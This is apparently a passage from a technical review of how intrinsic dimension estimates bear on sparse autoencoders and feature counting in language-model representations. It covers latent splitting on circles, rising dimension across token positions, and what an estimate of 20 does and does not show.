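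Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that if an autoencoder accurately reconstructs a smooth manifold using no more active latents than the manifold's local dimension, some nearby points must have different sets of active latents. A fixed set of *K* latents can produce only a *K*-dimensional flat region, so when *K* is smaller than the local dimension, the set has to change from point to point to cover a neighbourhood. Even when the two are equal, a fixed set cannot follow a curve. For example, a single latent can produce points only along one straight ray, not along an arc of a circle.

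Lubana and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations at a fixed position across many texts, and found that it rose steadily with position in two language models. Sparse autoencoders assume that the number of active latents stays about the same throughout a text, so they may have too few active latents later in the text. The rise conflicts with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who got similar results from texts of 20 and 128 tokens in Pythia and OPT. The two studies used different estimators, which may partly explain the conflict.

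An autoencoder can also use many latents to represent one factor. Michaud and colleagues trained small sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 latents to reconstruct points on a circle. The larger ones divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent for each, and the training loss kept falling slightly as the arcs got shorter. The circle has a linear dimension of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the largest autoencoder used 24 latents to represent it.

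In a simulation with one common feature of this kind and many ordinary ones, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the common one. Michaud and colleagues do not claim that this happens in practice. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the shape early. Whether dictionaries trained on real networks overcount depends on which case those networks' features resemble more.

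Researchers sometimes estimate the dimension of the dictionary of feature directions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies the Levina–Bickel estimator to the direction vectors, so each point in its cloud is a feature instead of an input. The estimate describes how the directions are arranged, and a low value doesn't limit how many features can be active at once.

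### What an estimate of 20 leaves open

An estimate of 20 for a layer is evidence that points differ in about 20 ways at the distance between neighbours, or in more if the estimator underestimates. This rules out descriptions in which only three or four continuous factors vary. The estimate is not a lower limit on the number of features active at one point, because in the example with planes, TwoNN gives about 6 although only two features are active. It also does not indicate how many features a dictionary for the layer should list.

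Many different sets of features can have the same intrinsic dimension. Twenty straight features, twenty circles and ten spheres all have an intrinsic dimension of 20, but their linear dimensions are 20, 40 and 30. Measuring the linear dimension as well rules out some sets, but twenty circles still have the same two dimensions as twenty straight features plus twenty features that are either present or absent.

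Dimension estimates based on distances cannot identify the features. Rotating the whole cloud leaves every distance unchanged, so the estimate is the same whichever directions represent French text or city names. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that dimensionality measures show "how complex the features are, but not *what* they are".

Researchers can attribute part of the dimension to a known factor by varying only that factor. Shai and colleagues varied each of their five processes in turn while keeping the other four fixed, and measured the linear dimension of each resulting cloud. The five dimensions added up to 14, but the pooled cloud had 12, so the directions for different processes overlapped slightly. The same procedure would work with intrinsic dimension and ordinary text wherever researchers can change only one property, such as the day named in a sentence.
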